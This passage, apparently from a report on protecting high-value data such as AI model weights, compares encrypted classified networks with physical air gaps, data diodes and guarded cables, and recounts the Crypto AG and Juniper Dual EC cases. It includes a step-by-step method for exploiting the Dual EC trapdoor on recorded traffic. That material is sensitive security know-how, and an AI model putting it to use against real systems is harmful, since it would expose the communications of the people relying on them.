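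Shared failures limit the benefit of a second layer even when the products improve. If each layer had a 0.1 percent chance of failure, adding a second layer would cut the risk a thousandfold if the layers failed independently, but only about tenfold if they had a tenth of their failures in common. The improvement can never exceed 1/s, where s is the share of failures in common. NSA keeps its risk assessments for the packages classified, so outsiders cannot check what it assumes about s.

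The calculation also assumes that failures in the two layers matter only if they happen in the same year. That is reasonable for an intruder who has to get through both gateways while they are running, but someone who has recorded the traffic can break one layer this year and the other ten years later.

The two layers can easily share weaknesses. Manufacturers often build on the same free software. In 2014, the Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, affected products from many companies at once. Two brands of gateway can contain the same processor or random-number generator, and a faulty generator could produce guessable keys in both. One administrator may have access to both workstations. The two certificate authorities may run the same software, or the same careless employee may guard the signing keys for both. Both layers also use AES, so a mathematical break in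 AES would weaken both, though it would also weaken any Type 1 device that uses AES.

NSA accepts two encryption layers as independent if they come from different manufacturers. A single manufacturer can supply both if it shows that they differ enough internally. It has to compare their cryptographic hardware, operating systems, code libraries and development teams, and the two code bases must differ significantly. It must also show that the risk of supply-chain tampering is no greater than with two suppliers. NSA then decides whether the documentation is sufficient.

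The second test looks stricter than the first. In its explanation of the rule, NSA asks a single manufacturer to account for chips and libraries its products share, while it treats products from different manufacturers as independent without that check. But two companies that buy the same chip and copy the same library could have more in common than two product lines developed separately inside one company. A careful buyer would therefore ask both suppliers for a comparison of their chips and libraries.

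### What it takes to run one

NSA describes CSfC's typical users only by type: the Pentagon, the military services, the intelligence agencies and other federal departments. It has also described, but only as a concept, a "Global Gray" network on which an agency such as DISA would run the grey layer as a service for large networks like SIPRNet. The claim that CSfC is faster in practice therefore rests mostly on statements by NSA and vendors. Delays in Type 1 projects are better documented, though much of the evidence is old.

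Under the 2018 CSfC package, a site that managed its own connection over the public internet needed an outer firewall, two encryptors, two administrative workstations and monitoring at two or more points. An auditor had to review the site's logs and alerts at least once a day. This is routine work for a headquarters with a security team, but a small outpost may find it harder than managing a HAIPE, a single controlled device that does the encryption.

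NSA also does not guarantee that any two products on its list are compatible, and it tells customers to test them. It recommends hiring a "trusted integrator", a contractor it has vetted for this work, but does not require one. An approved product may need retesting if the customer modifies it or sets it up differently from the version the laboratory tested.

Approved products also go out of date. NSA moves old ones to an archive list, and a customer who still has one must replace it when renewing the registration or changing the system, or sooner if necessary for security. Customers must renew every year, and the system must then meet the latest version of the package. These rules keep old equipment from staying in service for decades, but they also add costs after the initial purchase.

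The 2018 package did not make high availability a goal. Customers could add spare encryptors, but the basic design had a single chain of devices, and the failure of any one could cut the connection. NSA has since published guidance on keeping larger networks running when a site fails.

NSA considers CSfC appropriate for protecting data on its way to foreign nationals, provided the United States owns and operates all the equipment. NSA is still exploring arrangements in which a partner country would run its own end of the connection.

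### The trouble with commercial gateways

The main objection is that these products are among attackers' favourite targets. VPN gateways and firewalls are exposed to outside networks by design, and one flaw in a popular model can give attackers a way into thousands of organisations. In January 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered civilian agencies to deal with flaws in Ivanti's VPN gateways that attackers were already exploiting, and in September 2025 it issued a similar order about Cisco firewalls. Someone can also plant a flaw, as happened with Juniper's ScreenOS firewall software. Critics can reasonably question relying on two such products to protect military secrets.

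NSA replies that it does not expect any single product to be free of flaws. It requires the two layers to use different products so that one vulnerability is less likely to expose the data, and it requires customers to assess the supply chain of every component. It also analyses vulnerabilities in suitable products and issues notices of the risks, with advice on how to address them.

The layout also helps. Many attacks on commercial gateways go through a web page where remote staff log in or administrators change settings. In the multi-site design with an outer firewall, such a page should be unreachable from outside, because the firewall admits only encrypted tunnel traffic and a few approved supporting protocols. An attacker would need a flaw in the firewall or in the code that sets up and handles the tunnels. An attacker who took over the firewall would get traffic that is still encrypted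 twice. If they also took over the outer encryptor, they would get traffic encrypted once, the addresses on the grey network, and a position from which to attack the inner encryptor.

At that point monitoring should help, because the grey network should carry little except encrypted traffic, so an intruder's probing should stand out. But a skilled intruder may avoid detection, and if staff review the logs only once a day, an intruder who already knows of a flaw in the inner product could have most of a day to exploit it.

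Two layers of commercial encryption protect well against an attacker who can exploit a flaw in only one of them. They protect less well against a state that collects unpublished flaws in popular gateways and can wait until it has one for each layer. Type 1 equipment is harder for such a state to buy and study, though its security depends more on one certifier's judgement. CSfC's security also depends on how quickly customers install security updates. NSA requires customers to test and apply critical updates but leaves the procedure to local policy.

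## The case for a physical gap

Type 1 and CSfC networks both send ciphertext over lines that an opponent may be recording, and both depend on the encryption remaining secure. A physically air-gapped network has no such line, so outsiders can't collect ciphertext from traffic between sites and decrypt it later if someone breaks the algorithm or steals an old key. A remote attacker also can't send packets to an encryptor's outward-facing port, because the network has no such port.

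With a physical gap, an attacker needs a person or a piece of tampered equipment on the site. Intelligence services can arrange either, but each attempt costs money and risks an arrest, whereas a recorder on a fibre-optic cable can run for years unnoticed. The gap does not remove the risk from staff inside, who still log in with keys, make mistakes and can walk out with a drive.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI companies, accepts encrypted links between sites. But it lists as an open question whether long-distance links can withstand attacks by a hostile state, even with several encryptors in series.

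### Sealed sites and couriers

The strictest arrangement puts the computers, the data and everyone who uses them inside one perimeter. Google Cloud sells a single-zone version of its isolated cloud that a customer could run this way. It is one installation with its own management software, and it never needs to contact Google. Google recommends it mainly for first deployments and for work that can tolerate an outage, because a fault in the zone can take down everything in it.

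Two sealed sites can still exchange data if someone carries it. Staff at the first site copy the files onto a drive, encrypt it, record its serial number and hand it to a courier. They send the decryption key separately. At the second site, staff open the drive on a machine not connected to the main network and check the files for malicious software before loading them.

Moving data on an encrypted drive still relies partly on encryption, since a thief who takes the drive has the ciphertext. But the thief must first get the drive, and staff can notice that it is missing.

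Couriers are slow but can carry a lot of data. Suppose a car takes ten hours to deliver 100 terabytes, and copying at 10 gigabytes per second adds 10,000 seconds at each end. That is 8 × 10¹⁴ bits in 56,000 seconds, an average of about 14 gigabits per second, which is more than the 10-gigabit capacity that ExecutiveGov reported for SIPRNet. But a one-line question sent the same way would take at least ten hours to arrive, and the answer at least another ten. Couriers therefore suit backups, software and finished files, but not video calls.

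AI companies have used the method. In May 2025, an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos National Laboratory with armed security and the weights of the o3 model in locked metal briefcases, according to *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026), quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

### One-way links

A data diode is a link that can carry data in only one direction. It usually has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a light detector at the other, with no second fibre for a reply. Curt Nilsen, a manager at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, built an early version for arms control. According to Sandia's *One-way network link keeps systems secure*, he wanted to give unclassified monitoring data to people on both classified and unclassified systems, and sent it from a light-emitting diode to a photodetector.

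A firewall can also block traffic in one direction, but it does so with software, which an intruder may be able to change. sec-certs' *Data Diode Security Target* describes a product whose sender and receiver sit on separate circuit boards with separate power supplies. The sender's optical module contains only a transmitter, so even an intruder who controlled the computers on both sides could not send anything back over that fibre.

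Most internet software does not work over a one-way link. When a computer downloads a file, it sends back confirmation of the pieces that have arrived, and the sender repeats any that have not. A data diode blocks those replies, so engineers put a relay computer on each side. The first receives the file over a normal two-way connection and sends it through the diode, and the second reassembles it and passes it on. Because the first relay gets no confirmation that the file arrived, it may send several copies or add error-correcting data. Extra copies do not help if the receiver is unplugged, but they do protect against independent faults. If each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of arriving damaged, independently of the others, sending three reduces the chance of losing the file to one in a billion.

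What a diode protects depends on its direction as much as its hardware. A diode that only lets data in keeps secrets from leaving but can still admit an infected file. One that only lets data out, which a site might use for alarms and logs, keeps attackers out but can still leak a secret. A site that installs one of each has two-way communication again, although it can check the two streams separately. Owl Cyber Defense's *How Data Diodes Secure Critical Government Networks*, a vendor's page, says US agencies commonly combine diodes with cross-domain solutions, the gateways that check what passes between classification levels.

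### Guarded cables

A protected distribution system is a cable in a pipe or duct that carries unencrypted classified information through an area with weaker controls than the rooms at either end. The US rules are in CNSSI 7003, CNSS's *Protected Distribution Systems (PDS)* (2015). A military security checklist in STIG Viewer's *Protected Distribution System (PDS) Construction* (2025) still applied them last December.

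Anyone who reaches the wire or glass inside can read the traffic at once, so the protection depends on catching intruders in time. CNSS puts the emphasis on detecting a break-in rather than preventing it. In well-controlled surroundings a plain metal or plastic pipe may be enough. Elsewhere the owner must choose one of five stronger forms:

- A hardened carrier is steel tubing or ducting with sealed joints, usually inside one building.
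- A buried carrier lies at least a metre down, on land that the government or its contractor owns or leases. Where the threat is greater it also needs a casing of about 20 centimetres of concrete.
- A suspended carrier hangs at least five metres up between buildings, over similarly controlled land, and the owner must light the area at night.
- An alarmed carrier has sensors that report to an office with staff on duty at all hours, and guards must be able to respond within 15 minutes.
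- A continuously viewed carrier is under watch all day and night.

Unless the cable has an alarm or is under constant watch, someone generally has to inspect its whole length. For Top Secret traffic in an area of medium threat, CNSS requires four inspections a day at random times and four closer technical examinations a year.

CNSS forbids these cables in areas where the owner cannot control access, and requires approved encryption there instead. It also generally prefers encryption for connecting sites. That preference concerns how to protect an existing link, so it does not show that encryption is safer than having no link.

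| Means | What crosses the site's perimeter | Does it meet the strict definition? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single sealed site | Only what people carry | Yes |
| Encrypted drives | Data, by courier | Yes |
| Data diode | Data in one direction, if one end is outside | Only if the link and both networks stay inside |
| Protected distribution system | Readable traffic in both directions, if the cable leaves | Only if the whole route stays inside |

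Both conditional answers depend on where the owner draws the perimeter. A guarded cable between two buildings is internal wiring if one guarded fence encloses both, but it is a link that leaves the site if each building has its own perimeter and the ground between them is less secure.

### Radio, sound and power

Even with the network cable removed, computers give off stray signals as radio waves, sound and small changes in the power supply. TEMPEST measures guard against such signals in encryptors. Shielding standards are meant to keep the signals from being useful outside the area the owner controls. Under the CNSS rules for guarded cables, a specialist assesses each design and can require shielding, grounding or optical fibre in place of copper.

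An encrypted site needs similar shielding, because its red side handles the same readable data. Shielding therefore raises the cost of both designs and is a poor reason to choose between them.

### Systems that really are isolated

One well-documented air gap protects very little data. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, keeps the master signing key for the domain name system on offline devices in safes at two sites, in California and Virginia. About four times a year, staff and outside witnesses meet at one site, take a device from its safe and sign the working keys for the next few months. They move the files in and out on a USB drive. Only the signing equipment is isolated, and cameras in the room stream the ceremony to the public. In February 2020 a faulty lock on a safe delayed a ceremony by several days, which did no harm because the working keys were still valid.

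Los Alamos is a less clear case. After couriers delivered the weights in briefcases, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on its Venado supercomputer, which had moved to a classified network earlier that year. Researchers at several nuclear weapons laboratories in different places share Venado, and if they use it from their own sites, lines must leave the building. The laboratory's engineering standard, *Secure Communications*, allows classified lines outside a security area only with NSA-approved encryption or a protected transmission system. So although the weights arrived by hand, the machine that now holds them is probably on an encrypted network.

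### What cloud companies mean by "air-gapped"

Cloud companies that serve governments use "air-gapped" to mean that a system has no connection to the internet or to their public cloud. Defense One's *Amazon Offers 2nd Air-Gapped Cloud For Top-Secret Data* (2021) explained the term as "shut off" from the rest of the internet. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, says that GovCloud, its cloud for less sensitive government work, is not air-gapped because it connects to the internet. The usage is common elsewhere too. Mitchell (2026), in *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies*, described systems separated from "unsecured networks", which allows links to secured ones. Thiergart and colleagues call their proposed network air-gapped although encrypted links may join its sites.

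Most of these clouds have network connections that leave the building. AWS promises "complete physical and network isolation" for its Top Secret cloud, and on the same page offers customers dedicated high-bandwidth connections from their own premises. The cloud has more than one region, or group of data centres, and Defense One reported that the second is more than 1,000 miles from the first. On AWS Marketplace, the company Westway sells accredited rooms with an authorised connection already installed.

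Microsoft is more open about its clouds' links to other networks. *Azure Government Top Secret now generally available for US national security missions* describes the company's Top Secret regions as air-gapped, and MSSP Alert reported that they can connect to classified networks. Microsoft's Secret cloud has three regions more than 500 miles apart, and the company lists direct SIPRNet connectivity among its features. Customers can also reach the Secret cloud over a private line arranged by a connectivity provider, according to Microsoft's *Azure Government for national security*. Oracle also combines the two claims, describing "an air-gapped environment—directly connected to government networks".

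Google uses the term "air-gapped" for a system that can span continents. Its example has three zones in Virginia and three in Amsterdam. Google Cloud explains that an interconnection service can join such zones in a full mesh, with a path between every pair, while the system stays completely disconnected from Google's public cloud. The gap therefore lies between the customer and Google, and the customer's traffic still crosses the Atlantic.

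The companies say less about what protects the lines between classified regions. AWS (2026), describing its network in general, states that it encrypts all traffic between its data centres and regions before the traffic leaves its buildings, and adds a second layer for connections between regions where the links are outside its physical control. The CNSS rules are probably a better guide to the classified regions. Nobody could inspect 1,000 miles of guarded pipe four times a day, and much of the route would cross land the owner does not control. Any line between two such regions therefore almost certainly has approved encryptors at its ends, which makes the cloud an encrypted network like SIPRNet.

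Cutting a system off from the internet is still worthwhile because it removes the route most attackers use. Some of these products could also run with a strict physical gap. Oracle sells a single-rack version for use on the customer's premises, and Google's single-zone system would meet the strict standard if all its users were on site and no line connected it to anything outside.

### What the gap costs

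The cloud companies' figures give a rough idea of what isolation costs. A strict gap would cost more, because most of these systems can still use private lines.

Oracle (2026) expects an isolated region to take about a year to build and to need around 50 staff at first from the customer or a partner. It recommends starting with two regions, so that one can take over from the other. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped frequently asked questions* lists a starting price of $300,000 a month for an evaluation system. On the open internet, thousands of customers share a supplier's engineers and spare machines. An isolated customer needs its own engineers and spare machines, and with a strict gap so does each site, because a busy site cannot borrow another's computers.

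Backups are also less up to date. If a courier leaves for the second site once a day and drives for ten hours, the copy there can be up to 34 hours old when a fire destroys the first site.

Isolated networks receive updates late. Oracle's customers get them through a cross-domain solution or by a route outside the network, and their own staff install them. Oracle describes patching as "infrequent". With a strict gap, updates can only be carried in by hand. Each package needs checking on the way in, and staff may wait to collect several before making the trip, so a known flaw can stay unpatched for weeks.

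A physical gap also makes a network harder to monitor. One security team can watch a hundred encrypted sites from a single room, but an air-gapped site needs its own analysts or has to wait for someone to carry the logs out. *A One-Way Ticket to Computer Security* describes how a firm called Nelop Systems tried to solve this by joining two Raspberry Pi computers with a one-way optical component, so that health reports could be sent out of a protected network. The fix is sensible, but a network that sends reports off site this way no longer has a physical gap in the strict sense.

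Owners are likely to face many such requests, each with a good reason. The maker of the cooling system may want remote access for repairs, or a manager may want to read reports from home. The CNSS rules show how officials deal with similar pressure on guarded cables. An authorising official can approve departures from the standard by accepting the risk in writing. Some temporary set-ups of less than 30 days need no technical review. In 2015, CNSS gave owners of cables already running through uncontrolled areas a year to produce a plan and three years to comply, which suggests it expected to find such cables.

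### Why some would pay

People who favour a gap accept most of these costs, but answer that the owner can foresee and budget for them, while a broken encryptor may give no sign of failure. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) takes this position, recommending isolated facilities with data diodes for national security despite their limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted access. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026), a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, recommends air-gapped AI for defence, research laboratories and critical infrastructure. Much of its argument is about commercial AI services, whose operators can see what customers type. A well-encrypted private network would also address that worry, so the report supports a strict gap less strongly than its title implies.

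Some of the drawbacks of an air gap also provide protection. Moving data by hand is slow for thieves as well as staff, and nobody can copy terabytes overnight from another country. An unpatched flaw matters less when an attacker must first get something onto the site, but it still matters because malicious software has crossed air gaps on removable drives.

An air gap is more disruptive the more often data has to cross it. ICANN moves a few small files every three months, so it can tolerate a delay caused by a jammed safe. SIPRNet exists so that people at distant bases can exchange orders and reports all day, and it would be useless without links between them. Companies that train AI models fall somewhere between the two. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues), a RAND report on protecting the research ideas behind such models, warns that defending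 against the most capable states could require isolated facilities and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures might take years to prepare and need government help. The report leaves each organisation to decide which ideas justify them.

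## Whether the encryption equipment can be trusted

An encrypted network depends on its encryptors working as described. If the maker has weakened them, or someone has tampered with them since, anyone who knows how to exploit the flaw can read the traffic. The customer probably won't notice, because messages still arrive and still look random in transit. Crypto AG, a Swiss manufacturer, sold weakened cipher machines to governments for decades while US and West German intelligence secretly owned it. Juniper Networks, an American company, shipped firewalls for three years without knowing that an intruder had sabotaged their encryption.

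### How two intelligence services bought a cipher company

Boris Hagelin, a Swedish engineer, made his fortune from a portable cipher machine that the US Army used in the Second World War. After the war most countries used his equipment, and American codebreakers could read much of what it encrypted. In the early 1950s he developed a stronger model that they expected would end this access. William Friedman, the leading American codebreaker and a friend of Hagelin's, asked him to limit sales of his best machines. Dover and Aldrich's *Cryptography and the Global South* dates the understanding to a dinner in Washington in 1951. In 1960 the CIA put the arrangement in writing and paid Hagelin $600,000 for lost sales and $75,000 a year as a consultant.

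When French and German intelligence tried to buy Crypto AG in 1967, the CIA had to decide whether to join them. In June 1970, according to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, bought the company for 25 million Swiss francs, then about $7 million. They took half the shares each and excluded the French. A law firm in Liechtenstein hid the ownership, and almost none of Crypto AG's employees knew about it. The German company Siemens gave technical advice and was ready to pose as the owner if anyone asked.

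The German broadcaster ZDF, the Washington Post and Swiss television published the story in February 2020, as summarised in DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020). Their main sources were a 96-page CIA history and recollections by BND officers. Dover and Aldrich call both self-congratulatory, but the BND produced its version to correct the CIA's, so their agreement on the essentials is some evidence that those are accurate. The Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services also obtained the CIA history. The committee accepted it as authentic in its inquiry report, GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), but found errors in the details about Switzerland.

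### How the company weakened its machines

Hagelin's mechanical machines were secure only with the right settings, so the CIA and NSA agreed to rewrite the manuals to give different customers different instructions for safe use. NSA also designed a mechanism for one model, which customers ordered in large numbers. The mechanism looked stronger because it took longer to repeat itself, but it moved in a pattern that NSA could predict.

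Electronic machines gave NSA more room. They turned a key into a long stream of bits and combined that stream with the message. One common component is a shift register, a row of ones and zeros that shifts one place at each step. The bit that falls off the end joins the stream, and the machine fills the gap by adding bits from chosen places in the row. A 16-bit register can run for 65,535 steps before it repeats, and its output passes many tests for randomness, but anyone who obtains 32 consecutive bits can work out which places the machine adds and predict the rest of the stream.

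Crypto AG's designs were much more complicated, but NSA built in weaknesses that let an analyst with the design and a large computer break them. The machines generally did not secretly transmit their keys, though Crypto Museum gives one exception, a voice encryptor that hid the key in the signal at the start of each transmission.

More than 120 countries bought the company's equipment, including Iran, Saudi Arabia, the Vatican and many states in South America and Africa. DW reported that the Soviet Union and China never bought any. The owners had agreed that NATO members, Sweden and Switzerland could have secure versions. NSA kept removing allies from that list over the BND's objections, and by the late 1980s its targets included Italy, Spain, Greece and Belgium.

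By the agencies' own figures, NSA read about 57 percent of the enciphered messages it intercepted in 1977, and would have read at most 29 percent without Crypto AG. In 1988 it decrypted 19,000 Iranian messages, 80 to 90 percent of Iran's total.

### How it survived suspicion

Several customers did find weaknesses. Crypto Museum describes how the company kept them.

| Year | Customer | Complaint | Crypto AG's response |
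| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1976 | Italy and Egypt | The cipher in the H-460 machine was weak | Fitted a better algorithm that NSA could still break |
| 1978 | Egypt | A teleprinter encryptor was insecure | Rejected an employee's secure repair and supplied NSA's breakable one |
| 1979 | Argentina | Its navy had found a flaw in the HC-500 series | Offered replacement chips from NSA, which the navy accepted |
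| 1982 | Argentina | Britain and the United States had read its messages in the Falklands War | Blamed older analogue voice scramblers and insisted that the digital machines were safe |

The company's own engineers were harder to manage. Jürg Spörndli found that 100 characters of known text were enough to break the HC-500. Mengia Caflisch, who joined in 1978, designed a data encryptor that NSA could not read. NSA noticed too late to stop production, and 50 secure units went to banks. Peter Frutiger, the head of research, repaired a weakened encryptor for Syria, and the chief executive dismissed him in 1977. (Frutiger said in 2020 that he had known about the operation and left for reasons of conscience.)

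That year a former head of research, evidently Frutiger, told the Swiss federal police that German and American intelligence owned the company and had it weaken machines for export. The army's signals specialists wanted to examine a suspect machine, but it took them until 1982 to get one from a neighbouring country. They noticed that its circuits did not match the user documentation, but in 1983 they reported that they could neither prove nor finally disprove the allegation, even though they had a specific tip and the machine to examine.

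In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman who knew nothing of the operation, and held him for nine months. The BND paid his bail of $1 million. The company then dismissed him, and he publicly accused it of selling rigged machines. In 1994 the police questioned him and 20 other current and former staff and board members. Only two could describe any tampering, and the police never established who owned the firm. Swiss foreign intelligence had known since autumn 1993. GPDel found that it told the police it had no sign of foreign services behind Crypto AG, while it used what it knew to read other countries' messages.

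The Bühler affair helped drive out the BND, which transferred its shares to the CIA in June 1994. The journalist James Bamford had published an outline of the story in 1982, and the Baltimore Sun exposed much of it in 1995. The company denied everything and kept selling its equipment until the CIA dissolved it in 2018, 48 years after the purchase.

Switching suppliers did not always solve the problem either. In the 1980s Egypt lost patience and switched to Mils Electronic, an Austrian firm. Crypto Museum says the BND controlled that firm too, though it is unclear whether the BND managed to weaken its machines.

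### Dual EC and its two points

Crypto AG's owners weakened the cipher itself, but an attacker can instead weaken the source of its keys. A modern encryptor picks a random private value for the key exchange at the start of each connection. If an eavesdropper can predict that value, they can work out the key and read the traffic without breaking AES.

According to the trade magazine CIO, NSA championed the random number generator Dual EC, and NIST adopted it as a US standard. Dual EC has two public constants, P and Q, and anyone who knows a certain relation between them can predict its output. The researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson publicised the problem in 2007, according to lecture slides by Green, a cryptographer who later studied the Juniper case.

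The numbers from the earlier example of key exchange show how it works. Suppose the generator holds a secret number, its state, which starts at 7. Everyone knows the constants 23, 5 and 10. The generator raises 5 to the power of its state, divides by 23 and outputs the remainder, 17. Then it raises 10 to the same power, divides by 23 and keeps the remainder, 14, as its next state. With large enough numbers, an outsider who sees the 17 cannot work out the 14. But the person who chose the constants knows that 10 is the remainder when 5³ is divided by 23. That person can raise 17 to the power 3, divide by 23 to get the remainder 14, and then compute every later output, starting with 13.

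The real generator uses points on an elliptic curve, a curve whose points mathematicians can add together by a fixed rule. Adding a point to itself s times is easy, but working back to s is not practical. With state sᵢ, the generator computes

output: rᵢ = x(sᵢQ)

next state: sᵢ₊₁ = x(sᵢP)

where x means the point's horizontal coordinate. Suppose someone knows a number d for which P = dQ. Then

d(sᵢQ) = sᵢ(dQ) = sᵢP

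so multiplying the output point by d gives the next state. The generator drops two of the 32 bytes of each output, but an attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities for them in moments.

The designer can easily create such a pair by picking d and calculating one point from the other. Nobody else can tell from the points whether the designer did this or chose them at random.

### What went wrong at Juniper

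In December 2015 Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the software of its NetScreen firewalls, which many organisations used to encrypt traffic between sites. One part was a hidden password that let an intruder log in as an administrator. The rest let someone who had only recorded the encrypted traffic decrypt it.

Juniper released a patch but few details, so outside researchers compared the software before and after. CIO reported that the patch had changed Q back to an older value. Green's blog, Cryptography Engineering (2015), reported that Dual EC had been in the product for years before an intruder altered it in 2012.

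Juniper had some reason to think its use of Dual EC was safe. It replaced the standard's Q with its own, though it has not published how it chose that value. It also passed the output through a second, older generator, which should have hidden Dual EC's raw output. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2016) found that the second generator never ran. Both generators used the same variable to count bytes. Dual EC left it at 32, the value at which the second generator was supposed to stop, so the firewall used Dual EC's raw output.

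The 2008 release that introduced this bug also lengthened the nonce from 20 bytes to 32. A nonce is a random number that each side sends, unencrypted, at the start of a key exchange to make every exchange different. With a 20-byte nonce, the attacker would have had to guess 12 missing bytes, and the 2⁹⁶ possibilities are far too many to try. The 32-byte nonce held all 30 bytes of one output and the first two bytes of the next.

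After the change of 2012, someone who knew d for the new Q could read a recorded connection as follows:

1. Take the firewall's nonce from the recording.
2. Try every value for the two missing bytes. About half of the results are real points on the curve.
3. Multiply each point by d to get a possible next state, compute the output that would follow, and compare it with the last two bytes of the nonce. That usually leaves one or two candidates.
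4. Run the generator forward to find the firewall's private value for the key exchange. This works if the firewall made the nonce first, which it often did because it prepared both in advance and stored them.
5. Combine that private value with the public value from the other end, derive the keys and decrypt the traffic.

In some older configurations the attacker also needed a password that the two ends shared. Otherwise the attacker needed only a recording of the traffic and no further access to the firewall. Checkoway and colleagues tested the attack by loading a Q for which they knew d onto a real Juniper device. They could not prove that the 2012 intruder had kept a matching d, but there is no other obvious reason to replace the constant.

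Juniper told members of Congress in 2020 that a foreign government was behind the change, but it has not publicly said which one. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that people involved in Juniper's investigation blamed APT5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. Bloomberg also reported that Juniper had added Dual EC because the Pentagon, a major customer, insisted on it. Both claims rest on unnamed sources and an internal document, so outsiders cannot check them.

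If Bloomberg is right, the United States put a random-number generator with a possible trapdoor into a product that its own agencies bought, and another country took over the trapdoor by changing one number.

### What inspection can and cannot detect

Testing a device's output would have found neither problem, because both kinds of equipment produced streams that looked random and worked correctly with other devices of the same type.

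Reading the design works better. Crypto AG's engineers kept finding the weaknesses because they had the full designs and the skill to attack them. Few customers had either. Juniper found its problem while reviewing its source code, but only after about three years. An outside reviewer could have noticed much earlier that the software used Dual EC and that the second generator never ran. They could also have seen that Q had changed between versions, but not whether someone held the matching d. To settle that question, the maker has to show where Q came from, for example by deriving it from a published phrase with a public formula, so that it can't pick a convenient value.

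A customer who reviews source code also needs to know that the device runs that code. With reproducible builds, the maker arranges its tools so that anyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same program, and the customer compares their own compiled copy with the maker's. This would not have helped Crypto AG's customers, because the machines were built as the company's owners intended. At Juniper, it would have revealed the tampering only if the intruder had altered the finished program or the tools that built it. If the intruder had changed the source code, both copies would have contained the change and matched.

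Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires. It would very likely have caught Juniper's counting bug, since a specification would have required the second generator to run. But it cannot fix a bad specification. A proof for one of Crypto AG's machines would have shown only that the machine correctly carried out NSA's weak algorithm.

A second supplier would have protected Juniper's customers better than any of these checks. If the customers had run another maker's tunnel inside the Juniper one, as the Rule of Two requires, the altered constant alone would not have exposed their traffic. But Dual EC was a public standard, so both makers could have used it. Buying from two manufacturers also may not help if one intelligence service has influence over both, as Egypt's move to Mils shows.

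A more recent case shows that outsiders can sometimes find weaknesses in encryption equipment. In August 2025, researchers at Midnight Blue, a Dutch security company, reported that the software in an encrypted police and military radio used AES with 128-bit keys but reduced each key to 56 bits of real secrecy before using it. That cut the number of possible keys by a factor of 2⁷², or nearly five thousand billion billion. By 1998, a purpose-built machine could already search 56-bit keys in days. The keys were probably weakened because of export controls, and some buyers may have known. The researchers found the weakness by extracting and reverse-engineering the software, which a large customer could also have done before signing the contract.

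### National equipment or no sealed box at all

One reading of these cases is that a government should use encryptors designed and made in its own country. The Swiss committee (GPDel) reached that conclusion. Every check it knew of indicated that Crypto AG had never sold weak devices to the Swiss authorities, who could examine and influence the designs. GPDel wanted suppliers that develop and build their equipment in Switzerland and are demonstrably Swiss-owned, because the state has almost no influence over foreign suppliers.

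The committee's evidence shows that this is not enough. Another Swiss manufacturer had sold insecure devices to the federal administration, including the intelligence services, and to two large companies. The authorities fixed the problem once it became known. The committee concluded that a state needs its own experts, and that the skills of checking and breaking ciphers cannot be separated. Few governments have enough of these experts, and hardly any companies do.

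In the United States NSA has them, which is the best argument for Type 1 equipment. NSA has strong reasons to protect American secrets, and there is no public evidence that it has weakened the devices it certifies for them. But it also designed Crypto AG's weak algorithms and promoted Dual EC, so a buyer has to trust that NSA is protecting its communications rather than eavesdropping on them. An American agency can trust that fairly comfortably, but a foreign government buying American equipment has much less reason to.

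The other reading is that no buyer can fully check a sealed device. A laboratory usually has to destroy a chip to examine it closely, so the chip it examines can't be the one put into service. If a supplier has altered one encryptor in a batch of 100 and the buyer dismantles ten, the buyer has a 10 percent chance of finding it. Software also changes after the inspection. Juniper's altered constant reached customers in ordinary updates, so those who installed them promptly were exposed first.

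This second reading is right about certainty, but it isn't a reason to reject encryption in particular, because it also applies to every computer on the network. Both weakened products would have looked bad to a skilled team with the full design and the power to reject it. Type 1 examiners have that access, and so do the few customers large enough to demand it. Most buyers of commercial gateways rely on a laboratory to test the product against a list of standards, which can include a bad one, as it did with Dual EC.

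### The same hardware behind a physical gap

An air-gapped site also runs on hardware made by others. A tampered server can corrupt or destroy files, and a hidden radio transmitter could send data out past the guards. A tampered server is at least as dangerous on an encrypted network, where it can also attack other sites through encryptors that are working correctly.

A weak cipher matters much less behind an air gap, because an attacker also needs the encrypted messages. Swiss intelligence knew how Crypto AG's machines worked, but it still relied on military stations to intercept the messages from shortwave radio and, from 2000, satellite links. The only ciphertext an outsider could get from an air-gapped network is on a drive stolen from a courier.

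## Whether the keys can be kept safe

A sound encryptor gives no protection against someone who has its key. Copying a key can be much easier than breaking a cipher, and the owner may never find out, because the original is still in the safe. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, began selling keys to the Soviet Union in 1967, and his spy ring operated until 1985.

### The life of a key

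Encryptors in Walker's day used keys distributed on paper. For the KW-7, which encrypted teletype messages, NSA supplied a one-page list of settings for each network for each month. Every ship and shore station on the network had a copy, which a custodian signed for and locked in a safe. Each day an operator rearranged the plugs in the machine to match the list, so all stations had the same key. Custodians had to destroy the old list by the 15th of the following month and report that they had done so, and a central office in Washington kept the records.

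A key goes through the same stages today, though mostly without the paper. NSA produces and distributes the keys for US government systems. A typical key starts as random numbers and travels in encrypted form to a workstation at the customer's site. The custodian there copies it to a handheld fill device and plugs the device into the encryptor. The encryptor uses the key for a set time, called the cryptoperiod, then switches to the next key and erases the old one.

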